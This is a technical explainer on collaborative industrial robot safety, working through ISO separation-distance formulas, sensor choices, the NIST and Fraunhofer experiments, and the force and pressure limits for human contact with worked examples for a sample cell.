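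A second, simpler controller with its own sensors and a reserve battery could lower the robot if the main one fails. It would cover many software and power faults, but it wouldn't help much if an ankle motor had seized or the robot had slipped on coolant, because it would depend on the same legs and floor. Brakes or dampers in the knees could make the robot sink slowly without any software, although it might still topple sideways. Any of these that the designer relies on to protect people is a safety measure, like the gate stop, and the designer has to show that it works when the main controller doesn't.

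Keeping people out of the fall zone doesn't rely on the robot. For the 1.7 m robot in the example, this zone extends at least 1.7 m from its feet in every direction, and farther if the robot is walking when it loses power or is holding a part above its head.

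## Keeping a safe distance between people and a moving robot

A gate that stops the arm whenever someone comes in is simple, but production stops too. With speed and separation monitoring (SSM), the arm can keep working while people are nearby. The control system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Sensors locate the people near the robot.
2. The controller calculates how much distance the robot needs in order to stop in time.
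3. The controller compares this with the actual distance between each person and the nearest part of the robot.
4. If the actual distance is too short, the robot slows down or makes a protective stop.

The whole loop is a safety function, so the sensor and the software need the same kind of proven reliability as a gate switch.

### The separation formula

Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the calculation from ISO/TS 15066 into Annex L of Part 2, which is normative. If the person and the robot each keep a constant speed until the robot brakes, the required distance is:

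S = vh × (Tr + Ts) + vr × Tr + B + C + Zd + Zr

- vh is the person's speed towards the robot. If the system doesn't measure it, the integrator assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.
- Tr is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake. It includes the sensor's delay.
- Ts is the time the robot then takes to come to rest.
- vr is the robot's speed towards the person.
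- B is the distance the robot travels while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or other body part can get past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor responds.
- Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

The example arm takes 0.1 seconds to react. At 1.0 m/s, it then needs another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to brake. The table assumes the same deceleration at lower speeds.

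| Part of the distance | At 1.0 m/s | At 0.5 m/s | At 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walks, vh × (Tr + Ts) | 0.64 m | 0.40 m | 0.28 m |
| Arm moves before braking, vr × Tr | 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.03 m |
| Arm brakes, B | 0.15 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 m |
| Total before C, Zd and Zr | 0.89 m | 0.49 m | 0.31 m |

The person's walking accounts for 72% of the total at full speed and 89% at the lowest speed. The integrator can shorten the time people have to walk, but can't make them walk more slowly.

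These totals hold only if the sensor's delay fits within the 0.1 seconds. Each further tenth of a second adds 0.1 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.26 m to the required distance at full speed, because the person and the arm both keep moving. Doubling the arm's deceleration would shorten the distance by about 0.32 m, but it would also double the pull on the part in the gripper.

The intrusion distance, C, depends on the sensor. Under the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, C is 8 × (*d* − 14) mm for a vertical light curtain that detects objects of *d* millimetres, up to 40 mm. A curtain that detects a 14 mm finger therefore adds nothing, and one that detects a 30 mm hand adds 128 mm. A scanner near the floor detects only legs, and a person leaning forward can put a hand far ahead of their legs. For a horizontal detection zone at height *H* in millimetres, C is 1,200 − 0.4*H* mm, with a minimum of 850 mm, so a zone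 at 200 mm adds 1,120 mm.

If the integrator of the example cell uses such a scanner, with a Zd of 0.10 m and a Zr of 0.01 m, the required distance at full speed is 0.89 + 1.12 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 2.12 m. C accounts for more than half of this. Halving the speed to 0.5 m/s reduces the required distance by only 19%, to 1.72 m, compared with a 45% reduction before the allowances are added. Slowing the arm therefore helps much less with a floor scanner than with a fine light curtain.

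### Approach speeds and the revision of ISO 13855

The walking speed comes from ISO 13855. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the standard uses 2.0 m/s for hands and arms. If that speed gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s, but the result can't go below 500 mm.

This rule affects the slower speeds in the example. At 0.5 m/s, the hand speed gives 0.59 m, so the designer may use the walking speed but has to round 0.49 m up to 0.50 m. At 0.25 m/s, the hand speed gives 0.38 m, which is below the threshold, so the designer can't reduce it to 0.31 m. (Both figures leave out the allowances.)

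ISO replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the approach speeds still rest on being "time tested and proven in practical experience". Several other things changed:

- The "intrusion distance" is now the "reaching distance associated with a protective device", and the "minimum distance" is now the "separation distance".
- The basic formula, which was S = K × T + C, is now S = K × T + DDS + Z. K is the approach speed, T the overall response time and DDS the new symbol for the reaching distance. Z covers such things as measurement errors, reflections and fading brakes.
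- Light curtains that detect only objects larger than 40 mm now fall into different bands, with boundaries at 55 and 120 mm. The old boundary was at 70 mm.
- Someone inside the safeguarded space must not be able to reach out to the reset button, and the standard now covers how to calculate that reach.
- ISO added a calculation for hazards that move, and a definition of "speed and separation control", in which the machine may change its path as well as its speed.

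For a moving hazard, Pilz adds a term, SM, for how far the hazard travels. If the hazard does not accelerate, SM is its starting speed times the overall response time, minus half its deceleration times the square of the braking time. For the example arm, this is 1.0 × 0.4 − ½ × 3.33 × 0.3² = 0.25 m. Adding the person's 0.64 m gives 0.89 m, the same result as in Annex L.

The edition therefore does not affect this part of the calculation. It matters more for the allowances, because the 2010 edition, which Part 2 still cites, has no general Z term. Annex L has its own terms for position errors, but an integrator who places an ordinary light curtain by the older text could leave out a tolerance that the newer one lists. The integrator can still add it. SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) describes these additional distances as one of the main additions, though SICK sells the sensors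 and took part in the revision.

### Fixed zones and continuous calculation

The simplest way to apply SSM is to draw fixed zones on the floor plan. A scanner monitors both zones, and the robot slows when a person enters the outer warning zone and stops when a person enters the inner protective zone. The integrator draws the zones around the arm's full range of movement, so the distance calculation no longer needs a separate term for the arm's movement. In the example cell, the protective zone has to extend 0.64 + 1.12 + 0.10 = 1.86 m beyond the furthest point the arm and its part can reach.

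With continuous calculation, the controller measures the distance to a person from the arm's current position. Suppose the arm is working inside the mill, 1.5 m short of its furthest reach towards the bench, and someone stands 1.0 m beyond that limit. A fixed-zone system would stop the arm because the person is inside the zone. A continuous system would let the arm keep moving because the actual gap is 2.5 m, more than the 2.12 m needed at full speed.

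A gradual slowdown also has to start early enough. The example arm takes 0.25 seconds to slow from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s, including its reaction time. In that time, a person can walk 0.40 m and the arm can move 0.21 m. For the gap to still be 0.49 m when the arm reaches the lower speed, the slowdown has to begin at 1.10 m, plus the usual allowances. If it began at 0.89 m, someone walking straight at the arm would trigger a full stop almost at once.

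*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* applies three designs to one job, fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage. One has a fence, one has fixed sensors, and one is an autonomous robot whose safety space moves with it. The third design suits a fuselage with fasteners spread over a large area. For an arm bolted to the floor, the freedom of a moving safety space may not justify the extra work, because the safety system must reliably track the arm's position and speed, and the integrator has to test many more situations. A boundary that moves with the arm is also harder for workers to judge than a painted zone they can see.

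### Choosing a sensor

Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Tech Briefs that ISO leaves the choice of sensor largely to the integrator. The delays below are round figures for comparison, and a real design would use the manufacturer's figures. The next column shows each delay multiplied by the combined speed of 2.6 m/s from the example.

| Sensor | What it can detect | Delay | Distance used up | Where it is blind |
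|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | A finger or hand crossing a plane | 0.03 s | 0.08 m | Anyone who is already past it |
| Scanner near the floor | A leg | 0.08 s | 0.21 m | Hands and heads above its plane; people behind objects |
| 3D camera overhead | An arm or body, depending on range | 0.20 s | 0.52 m | Areas behind the arm or machinery; some shiny surfaces |
| Sensors on the arm | A nearby body part | 0.05 s | 0.13 m | Beyond their short range; behind the part in the gripper |

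The slow camera can still allow a shorter separation distance than the scanner. Its longer delay adds 0.31 m, but if it reliably detects an outstretched hand, the integrator may be able to cut most of the 1.12 m that the scanner needs for C. That depends on the camera qualifying as a safety device. IEC TS 61496-4-3, a technical specification from 2022, covers protective devices that use stereo vision. It is harder to prove that a camera qualifies if it relies on a trained model to recognise people.

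A light curtain suits the bench, where people reach in through one opening. It can trigger a stop but can't be used to slow the robot gradually, because it doesn't measure how far away a person is.

Sensors on the arm move with the hazard and can cover areas that a fixed device can't. *Modular Lidar System for Multiple Field-of-View Ranging* describes laser rangefinders on the robot's surface, and *Flexible sensor concept and an integrated collision sensing for efficient human-robot collaboration* combines 3D sensors on the arm with others in the room. In February, Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced certification for a commercial arm with built-in proximity detection, safety functions at PL d and a top speed of 10 m/s.

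The certificate is for Part 1, so it covers the arm but not the finished application. The top speed would also require a large separation distance. An arm moving at 10 m/s that reacted in 0.05 seconds and braked at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity, would need 1.6 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.05 + 1.0 = 1.9 m before any allowances, more than twice the MR-1's reach of 0.9 m. The arm could use such a speed only while its sensors confirmed that nobody was nearby.

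### The NIST experiments

*A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test system that NIST researchers built while ISO/TS 15066 was still a draft. They placed two laser scanners about 5 m apart and 0.4 m above the floor, on either side of a robot that hung from a rail. Their software drew a circle around each moving object and one each around the robot's tool, forearm, elbow and base. It paused the robot when the gap between an object and the robot became too small, and the robot resumed by itself when the gap was large enough again.

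The team then pushed a wheeled mannequin towards the robot as it moved back and forth over about two metres. A separate infrared camera system, with a maximum error of 5.3 cm, recorded both their positions.

| Person's speed in the formula | Robot speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s | Stopped in time |
| Measured | 0.5 m/s | Stopped in time |
| Measured | 1.0 m/s | Stopped in time |
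| Measured | 2.0 m/s | Still moving at the limit |

The limit was a gap of 1.15 m, which allowed for the size of the mannequin and the robot, so the failure at 2.0 m/s was not a collision. The researchers suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position caused the failure.

Another possible cause is an allowance missing from their calculations. They allowed 0.9 m for the person and 0.25 m for the robot, which together make up the 1.15 m limit. Their printed calculation for the fixed case includes only the 0.9 m and gives a stopping threshold of 2.15 m. With both allowances, the threshold would be 2.40 m. The calculation for measured speeds also omits the 0.25 m. If the controller did too, it ordered every stop 0.25 m late, and at the lower speeds there was enough spare distance to hide the error.

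In the researchers' test, the scanners and their network took 0.251 seconds to detect the mannequin and report it, and the robot took another 0.113 seconds to react. The researchers had not tried to optimise the data links, and they say such delays would be too long for real use. If the example cell had the 0.251-second detection delay on top of its own 0.1 seconds, its safe distance at full speed would grow from 0.89 to 1.54 m.

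These trials provide only modest support for the formula. Each plotted trial had a handful of approaches, and a mannequin on wheels doesn't swing its arms, change direction unexpectedly or stumble as a person might. Two members of the team, Marvel and Norcross, later wrote guidance on the method as published in ISO/TS 15066. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (2016) assigns SSM to external observer systems built into the cell, much like the scanners in the team's own tests.

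### False stops and lost production

A larger protective zone lets the robot move faster, but it also makes the robot stop more often for people who are only walking past. The better size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the integrator designs the cell.

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) measured foot traffic in two working factory cells. Over several shifts, a camera recorded where people went and whether they were working at the cell or passing by. The researchers replayed these paths against several possible zones, counted the stops each would have caused, and compared the time lost to those stops with the time lost by running at a lower speed. They used the camera data only to suggest changes, which a safety engineer had to approve, so a camera error could lead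 to a poor suggestion but couldn't disable the existing scanner.

The method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m in one cell. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. The underlying data are confidential, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the new zones rather than other changes during the test.

With the smaller zone, the robot has to move more slowly, because it needs just as much distance at a given speed when someone approaches, even if people usually stay out of part of the floor. In the example cell, cutting 0.31 m from the 0.89 m would lower the permitted speed from 1.0 to about 0.62 m/s. Arm movements that take 20 seconds per part at full speed would then take 32 seconds. If each needless stop adds six seconds, the smaller zone saves time only if it prevents more than two such stops per part.

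Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. Two-thirds expected safety data to help them assess risks, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running. The Fraunhofer team met the same reluctance and found no test customers beyond the first two, partly because any change to an approved cell requires another risk assessment.

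Trolleys and other machines can also cause false stops, because a simple scanner reacts to them as it does to people. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes distinguishing people from machines. This could prevent many false stops where driverless carts pass often, but mistaking a person for a cart is far worse than the reverse.

Controllers that continuously adjust the robot achieve larger gains, though mostly in simulations or laboratories. Bajrami and colleagues report that one such controller, by Scalera and colleagues, cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with fixed zones and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method.

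An even larger difference appears in a comparison by Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*. Their controller uses a person's measured speed and acceleration to predict the smallest gap that would occur if the robot braked now. It then chooses motions that keep this gap above 0.25 m, checking 500 times a second. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, they compared three controllers:

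| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit, fixed path | 41 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Prediction, small detours allowed | 789 | 92.9% | 0.81 |
| Prediction, free detours | 994 | 62.9% | Not applicable |

The conventional controller did badly because, with the settings used, it required 1.48 m of separation at 1.0 m/s and stopped at 0.49 m. The predictive controllers could also leave the planned path, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prediction. The lap counts also look too far apart. If a robot running at 0.81 of its planned speed finishes 789 laps, one running at 0.15 should finish roughly 150, so the real gain is probably closer to fivefold than nineteenfold.

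When a person moved quickly towards a real arm in a test of the predictive method, the arm sometimes kept approaching for a moment even though the predicted gap was already below the minimum, because it couldn't reverse fast enough. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin, which would reduce the production gained by using the method. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is hard to reconcile with these delays.

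### Disputed assumptions

ISO 13855 assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and doesn't cover running, jumping, falling or people under 14. If someone ran at the example arm at 3 m/s from 0.89 m away, they would meet it after about 0.23 seconds, while it was still moving at nearly 0.6 m/s. Most of the impact would come from the runner's own speed, so they would hit a stationary arm almost as hard. Increasing the distance for every cell would therefore take up a lot of space for a limited benefit. But if an emergency exit leads past the cell, running is foreseeable, and the integrator should put a barrier there or calculate the distance with a higher speed.

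Others object that the formula is too cautious because it assumes everyone is walking straight at the robot. It allows the same 0.64 m for someone standing still at a workbench as for someone walking towards the arm. Using measured speeds would reduce the distance for a stationary person from 0.89 to 0.25 m, but this is too little because people can start moving at any time. A person who accelerates at 3 m/s² covers 0.24 m in the 0.4 seconds before the arm stops. Adding this gives 0.49 m, which is still much less than 0.89 m, but the sensor must then measure speed as reliably as position.

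The draft that NIST tested also ignored direction, so a robot had to stay still even while a person was walking away from it. It made no allowance for the robot's own retreat either. If the example arm moves away from someone at 1.0 m/s, its 0.25 m of stopping travel increases the gap, so 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 m would be enough. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, go further and let the robot retreat at any speed. This is reasonable for one person and one point on the arm, but the arm's elbow can swing out as the gripper pulls back, and moving away from one person may mean moving towards another.

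When several people are near the robot, its speed depends on the one who needs the most distance. If each person spends 5% of the time inside the protective zone, independently of the others, the arm will be stopped about 19% of the time with four people and about 40% with ten. Hartmann and colleagues note that the handbook for an SSM application must now state how many people the application is designed for, as well as the stopping distances.

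People can also hide each other from the sensors. In the NIST system, someone standing near one scanner could hide a colleague approaching from behind. The software could map these hidden areas, but at the time of the tests it didn't yet pass them to the controller. It also ignored places where fixed objects stood, so if someone moved a conveyor without updating the map, a person could walk undetected into the space where it had been. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford et al., 2012) extended the tracker to monitor hidden areas.

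The cautious solution is to assume that someone is standing just out of sight. If a stack of castings 0.6 m from the example arm could hide a person, the arm would have to run well below full speed whenever it passed the stack. Moving the castings costs less than losing that time or adding another scanner.

SSM is hardest to use for close work. Lucci and colleagues point out that it works well when people enter the robot's space occasionally, but if they spend much of their time there, the robot has to creep or stand still. Suppose the worker at the example bench stays 0.4 m from the delivery point and, with a good camera, C is zero and Zd is 0.10 m. If the worker's hand moves at 2.0 m/s, the arm could approach the delivery point at only about 0.14 m/s and would have to stop 0.3 m from the worker. The worker would have to reach for every part after the arm had stopped, or step back while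 the arm delivered it.

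## Allowing contact within limits of force and pressure

With speed and separation monitoring, the arm in the example cell would have to stop about 0.3 m short of the worker at the bench. Power and force limiting (PFL) would let it bring the part up to the worker's hand, because contact is acceptable if it is gentle enough.

According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a robot that works this way normally needs safety functions that limit its force, its speed and the space it can reach. Padding, rounded surfaces and elastic gripper fingers also help, and they don't depend on electronics. DGUV considers large, angular or heavy parts unsuitable, because a heavy part's inertia usually makes the contact exceed the limits. The 5 kg part in the example cell is heavy enough that the integrator has to do the calculation.

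### Clamping and free impact

ISO's technical specification *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016) distinguishes two types of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp a body part against something else, such as a hand between the machined part and the benchtop. In transient contact, the body part can recoil or pull away, as when the robot's arm bumps a person's forearm in mid-air. People tolerate a brief knock better than a lasting squeeze of the same force, so the limits for transient contact are higher for most of the body.

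Many contacts don't fit neatly into either the transient or the quasi-static type. For example, an arm might press a hand against the bench, detect the contact and back off after 0.2 seconds. The hand can't recoil, but it is held only briefly. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, point out that the specification defines the two types by freedom of movement in one place and adds the duration of the contact in another. They found five ways to assess such a case, with different limits or different speeds. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, a paper from the same year, counts it as transient, whereas the definition based only on freedom of movement makes it quasi-static. The permitted force on a hand is twice as high for transient contact as for quasi-static contact.

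Under DGUV's measurement rules, the brief peak in force at the start of a clamping test must stay below the transient limit, and the force that remains must stay below the quasi-static limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, put the boundary between the two phases at 0.5 seconds.

### Limits for 29 points on the body

The specification sets a pressure limit for each of 29 points, from the middle of the forehead to the calf, and a force limit for each of the 12 body regions that contain them. Annex M of the 2025 edition of Part 2 keeps these limits unchanged, according to Zanella and colleagues. The table shows some of the limits as DGUV lists them. Stiffness is the force needed to compress the body region by one millimetre.

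| Body region | Force when clamped | Force in free impact | Pressure when clamped | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 110–130 N/cm² | 150 N/mm |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 25 N/mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² | 10 N/mm |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180–190 N/cm² | 40 N/mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 75 N/mm |
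| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² | 60 N/mm |

A contact must stay within both limits. The pressure limit covers narrow edges, such as a burr. A wide padded surface hardly marks the skin, but with enough force it can damage deeper tissue or knock the worker over, so a force limit is also needed.

For free impact, the force and pressure limits both double everywhere except on the skull and face. DGUV wants the layout of the cell to rule out contact with the head, even in foreseeable misuse. If that isn't fully possible, the integrator has to minimize such contacts and measure them. Contact with the eyes or larynx is not allowed at any force.

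Keeping the arm low is a common way to protect the head, but how well it works depends on how people stand. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot whose gripper works between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor. Its safety analysis rates contact with the head as unlikely because this range is below average head height. A worker who leans over the bench to see why a part has jammed could easily have their face at 1.2 m, and DGUV lists leaning in or over to watch the work among the situations an integrator should expect.

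### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

An integrator can't program a robot with "140 newtons on the chest", but can limit its speed. To convert one into the other, ISO models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring is the body's soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation:

1. The robot, with effective mass mR, approaches a motionless body part of mass mH at speed v. The effective mass is how heavy the robot feels at the point of contact.
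2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is v × mR / (mR + mH).
3. The kinetic energy lost by this moment is ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/mH + 1/mR.
4. The spring has stored that energy. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k).
5. Setting the two energies equal gives v = F/√(μk).

If F is the force limit, v is the highest permitted speed. The result doesn't depend on what happens after maximum compression. ISO/TS 15066 assumes that the two masses don't bounce apart, but Zanella and colleagues show the same formula follows without this assumption.

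For the robot's effective mass, the specification offers an approximation, mR = M/2 + mL, where M is the mass of the moving parts and mL is the load. The example arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 5 kg, so mR is 20/2 + 5 = 15 kg. (Strictly, the load includes the gripper. If the gripper accounts for 2 kg of the 20 kg, mR becomes 16 kg, which hardly changes the results.)

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues quote the specification's masses of 0.6 kg for a hand and 40 kg for the back. The chest also counts as 40 kg. For a free hand, μ is 0.6 × 15 / 15.6 = 0.58 kg, and the highest speed is 280/√(0.58 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s, where 75,000 is the stiffness in newtons per metre.

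| Contact | Mass of body part | μ | Highest speed at 280 N | Force at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hand | 0.6 kg | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s | 208 N |
| Chest | 40 kg | 10.9 kg | 0.54 m/s | 522 N |
| Hand against the bench | Treated as infinite | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s | 1,061 N |

The arm has to approach the chest at less than half the speed allowed for the hand, even though the chest is softer and has the same force limit. The trunk is heavy and stays in place, so it absorbs more energy than a light hand, which moves away before the arm has transferred much. The example arm's full speed of 1.0 m/s is acceptable for contact with a free hand but too fast for contact with the chest.

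The last row uses an infinite mass for a clamped body part because it can't recoil, following Zanella et al. and Lucci et al. The integrator earlier slowed the arm to 0.25 m/s near the bench. At that speed, the formula gives a first peak of 265 newtons on a trapped hand, just below the limit of 280.

However, the two-mass model leaves out the motors. The force peaks about 0.02 seconds after first contact, and the example arm needs 0.1 seconds to react. If the motors kept it moving at 0.25 m/s for the rest of that time, it would travel about another 20 mm. A hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm reaches the clamping limit of 140 newtons after less than 2 mm of compression. Unless there is room for a hand under the gripper, the arm therefore needs motors that can't push that hard, or a force limit that acts much faster than its ordinary protective stop.

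The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the two bodies. A worker's hand moving towards the arm at 2.0 m/s, the hand speed in ISO 13855, hits even a motionless arm with a force of 416 newtons. No speed limit on the robot can prevent that, but an integrator who runs the robot at the full 1.35 m/s leaves no allowance for the worker's own movement.

### When pressure sets the limit

The lowest pressure limit on the hand is for the back of the hand, at 190 N/cm² when clamped and double that, 380 N/cm², in a free impact. If the contact area in a free impact is smaller than 280/380 = 0.74 cm², the hand reaches this pressure limit before the 280 N force limit, so the permitted force shrinks with the area. Over larger areas, the force limit applies first. The table is based on the assumption that the force spreads evenly over the contact area.

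| Part that touches the hand | Contact area | Permitted peak force | Free hand | Hand against the bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded gripper | 2 cm² | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Rounded edge | 0.5 cm² | 190 N | 0.91 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Burr, 10 mm long and 0.5 mm wide | 0.05 cm² | 19 N | 0.09 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

With the burr, the arm would take about half a minute to move half a metre towards the bench. If it clamped a hand there, the lasting force could be no more than 9.5 newtons, a fifth of the part's weight. Tools and parts often have edges, so in DGUV's experience clamping pressure usually determines the design.

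A larger contact area allows a higher speed only while pressure is the binding limit. According to DGUV, the force limits have a separate origin and always apply, so on the back of the hand, increasing the area beyond 0.74 cm² allows no further increase in speed. Zanella and colleagues' statement that doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² allows twice the speed therefore does not hold there.

No integrator should rely on the calculation in the burr's row, because ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and says to avoid sharp contact in all cases. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, note that the data behind the limits don't extend to edged or pointed shapes. To start filling the gap, they swung a metal wedge, an edge and a thin sheet at the feet of dead pigs, used as substitutes for human hands. In 1,080 glancing impacts at 1.0 to 2.0 m/s, they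 counted 107 skin cuts and seven tendon injuries. The steeper of two angles caused 80 of the cuts. Glancing blows did less harm than square ones in earlier tests, so assuming a square hit is conservative. Pig skin varies a lot in thickness, so these results are only a rough guide to human hands, but they support removing the burr in the mill instead of looking for a safe speed for it.

### Where the limits come from

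DGUV traces the pressure limits in ISO's table to an experiment on volunteers at the University of Mainz, the force limits to a review of 180 publications, and the factor of two for free impact to two older papers. Earlier German recommendations had set limits by analogy with closing edges, the places where a moving part can catch someone.

In the Mainz experiment, researchers pressed a metal block against 100 adults at the 29 points. The block's face measured 14 × 14 mm and had rounded edges. Each person stopped the test when the pressure began to hurt, and the researchers recorded the highest pressure under the block.

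ISO sets the limit at the 75th percentile of these results. Three-quarters of the volunteers had already begun to feel pain at or below that pressure, so a robot that just meets the limit would cause most people slight pain.

ISO's force limits are based on injury. They are set below AIS 1, the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use for accidents. Because the pressure limits are based on pain, there is no reason to expect the two sets of limits to agree.

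#### The Fraunhofer experiments

The Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg tested force and pressure together, in both clamping and impact. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, report about 29,000 observations on 112 people at 28 points on the body. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because it lies close to vital nerves.

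To test clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block into the body at 1 mm per second until the volunteer pressed a switch. To test impact, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot repeatedly, usually 0.05 m/s faster each time, until the volunteer said it hurt. The researchers used the Mainz block for edges and a foam disc 30 mm across for blunt contact. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow.

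Behrens and colleagues then proposed new limits, also at the 75th percentile, for a workforce that is 70% male. The table compares some of them with ISO's.

| Point on the body | Clamping force, ISO / proposed | Impact force, ISO / proposed | Clamping pressure, ISO / proposed | Impact pressure, ISO / proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 140 / 150 N | 280 / 250 N | 190 / 170 N/cm² | 380 / 470 N/cm² |
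| Breastbone | 140 / 80 N | 280 / 110 N | 120 / 50 N/cm² | 240 / 80 N/cm² |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 / 60 N | 220 / 90 N | 140 / 50 N/cm² | 280 / 60 N/cm² |
| Temple | 130 / 60 N | 130 / 90 N | 110 / 50 N/cm² | 110 / 70 N/cm² |

The two sets agree fairly well for the back of the hand but poorly for the trunk and head. With a chest limit of 110 newtons, the example arm could approach at only 0.21 m/s instead of 0.54 m/s.

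A control group of 11 people repeated the Mainz test with the same kind of block, but the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. On average, the Mainz pressures were nearly three times as high as the control group's. At the abdominal muscle, the 90th percentile was 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in Magdeburg. Behrens and colleagues argue that the Mainz figure doesn't fit the Mainz team's own force data. A pressure of 335 N/cm² over even one square centimetre of soft tissue would need about 335 newtons, but the Mainz team reported only 36.

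The pressure film may be part of the problem. It didn't cover the rounded edges of the block, so both teams had to estimate the pressure there, and Behrens and colleagues couldn't confirm that their estimates were right. Eleven people is also a small group. But Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 points in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, and their results are much closer to those from Magdeburg, about 20% higher on average. At least for soft parts of the body, ISO's pressure limits are probably too high to mark the start of pain.

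ISO nevertheless kept the old values in 2025, although the 2016 specification had said they were expected to evolve. Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, co-wrote the Fraunhofer paper, so the committee must have known about the new data.

### Disputes about the limits

#### Pain or injury

Behrens and colleagues themselves doubt that the start of pain is the right criterion. None of their volunteers suffered even a slight injury. They cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. Since speed in the formula is proportional to force, a limit based on bruising would let a robot move about three times as fast. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues also object that a risk assessment needs a measure of how severe the harm is, which pain doesn't provide.

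The case for the pain limit is that researchers can measure it safely on volunteers and that it leaves a margin for error, since people's bodies and robots' forces both vary more than the formula allows. There is also little experimental work on where slight injuries begin. Behrens and colleagues knew of only one pilot study with several participants.

The margin also varies across the body. Three times the proposed impact limit for the breastbone is 330 newtons, not far above the 280 newtons ISO permits. If the ratio of three holds there, the present chest limit is closer to bruising than to pain. On the back of the hand, three times the proposed limit is 750 newtons, so ISO's limit leaves a wide margin.

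KANBrief (2015), the journal of the German commission KAN, raised an older objection. It called allowing any involuntary contact "untenable" because nobody knew how to assess the stress of fearing a collision or of being hit repeatedly. The force and pressure limits don't account for this stress. An arm that bumps the bench worker with every part, once every four minutes, would do so 120 times in an eight-hour shift, and each bump could be within the limits. DGUV tells integrators to keep contact to a minimum, which is a better guide here than the table.

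#### Differences between people

In the Fraunhofer tests, men had higher pain thresholds than women at more than half of the places tested on the body, but ISO's table gives the same limits for both sexes. For a blunt impact on the breastbone, the statistical model puts the men's threshold at about 1.7 times the women's. If everyone at the example bench were a woman, the proposed limit of 110 newtons would fall to about 75.

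Many of the other studies can't help with this because they tested only men. For example, Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men at 29 points on the body, measuring when pain began and the most pain they could bear.

Body weight may matter too. Behrens and colleagues left it out of their model because earlier research had found it less important than sex. However, *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* cites evidence that obese people feel pain at significantly lower pressures. An integrator who doesn't know who will work at the bench has good reason to stay well below the limits.

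#### The factor of two

ISO sets the force and pressure limits for free impact at twice those for clamping. Behrens and colleagues found that people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in an impact as in clamping, and 2.8 times as much pressure. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which reports impact tests on two points of the body, gives the typical ratio of impact to clamping in the literature as about two.

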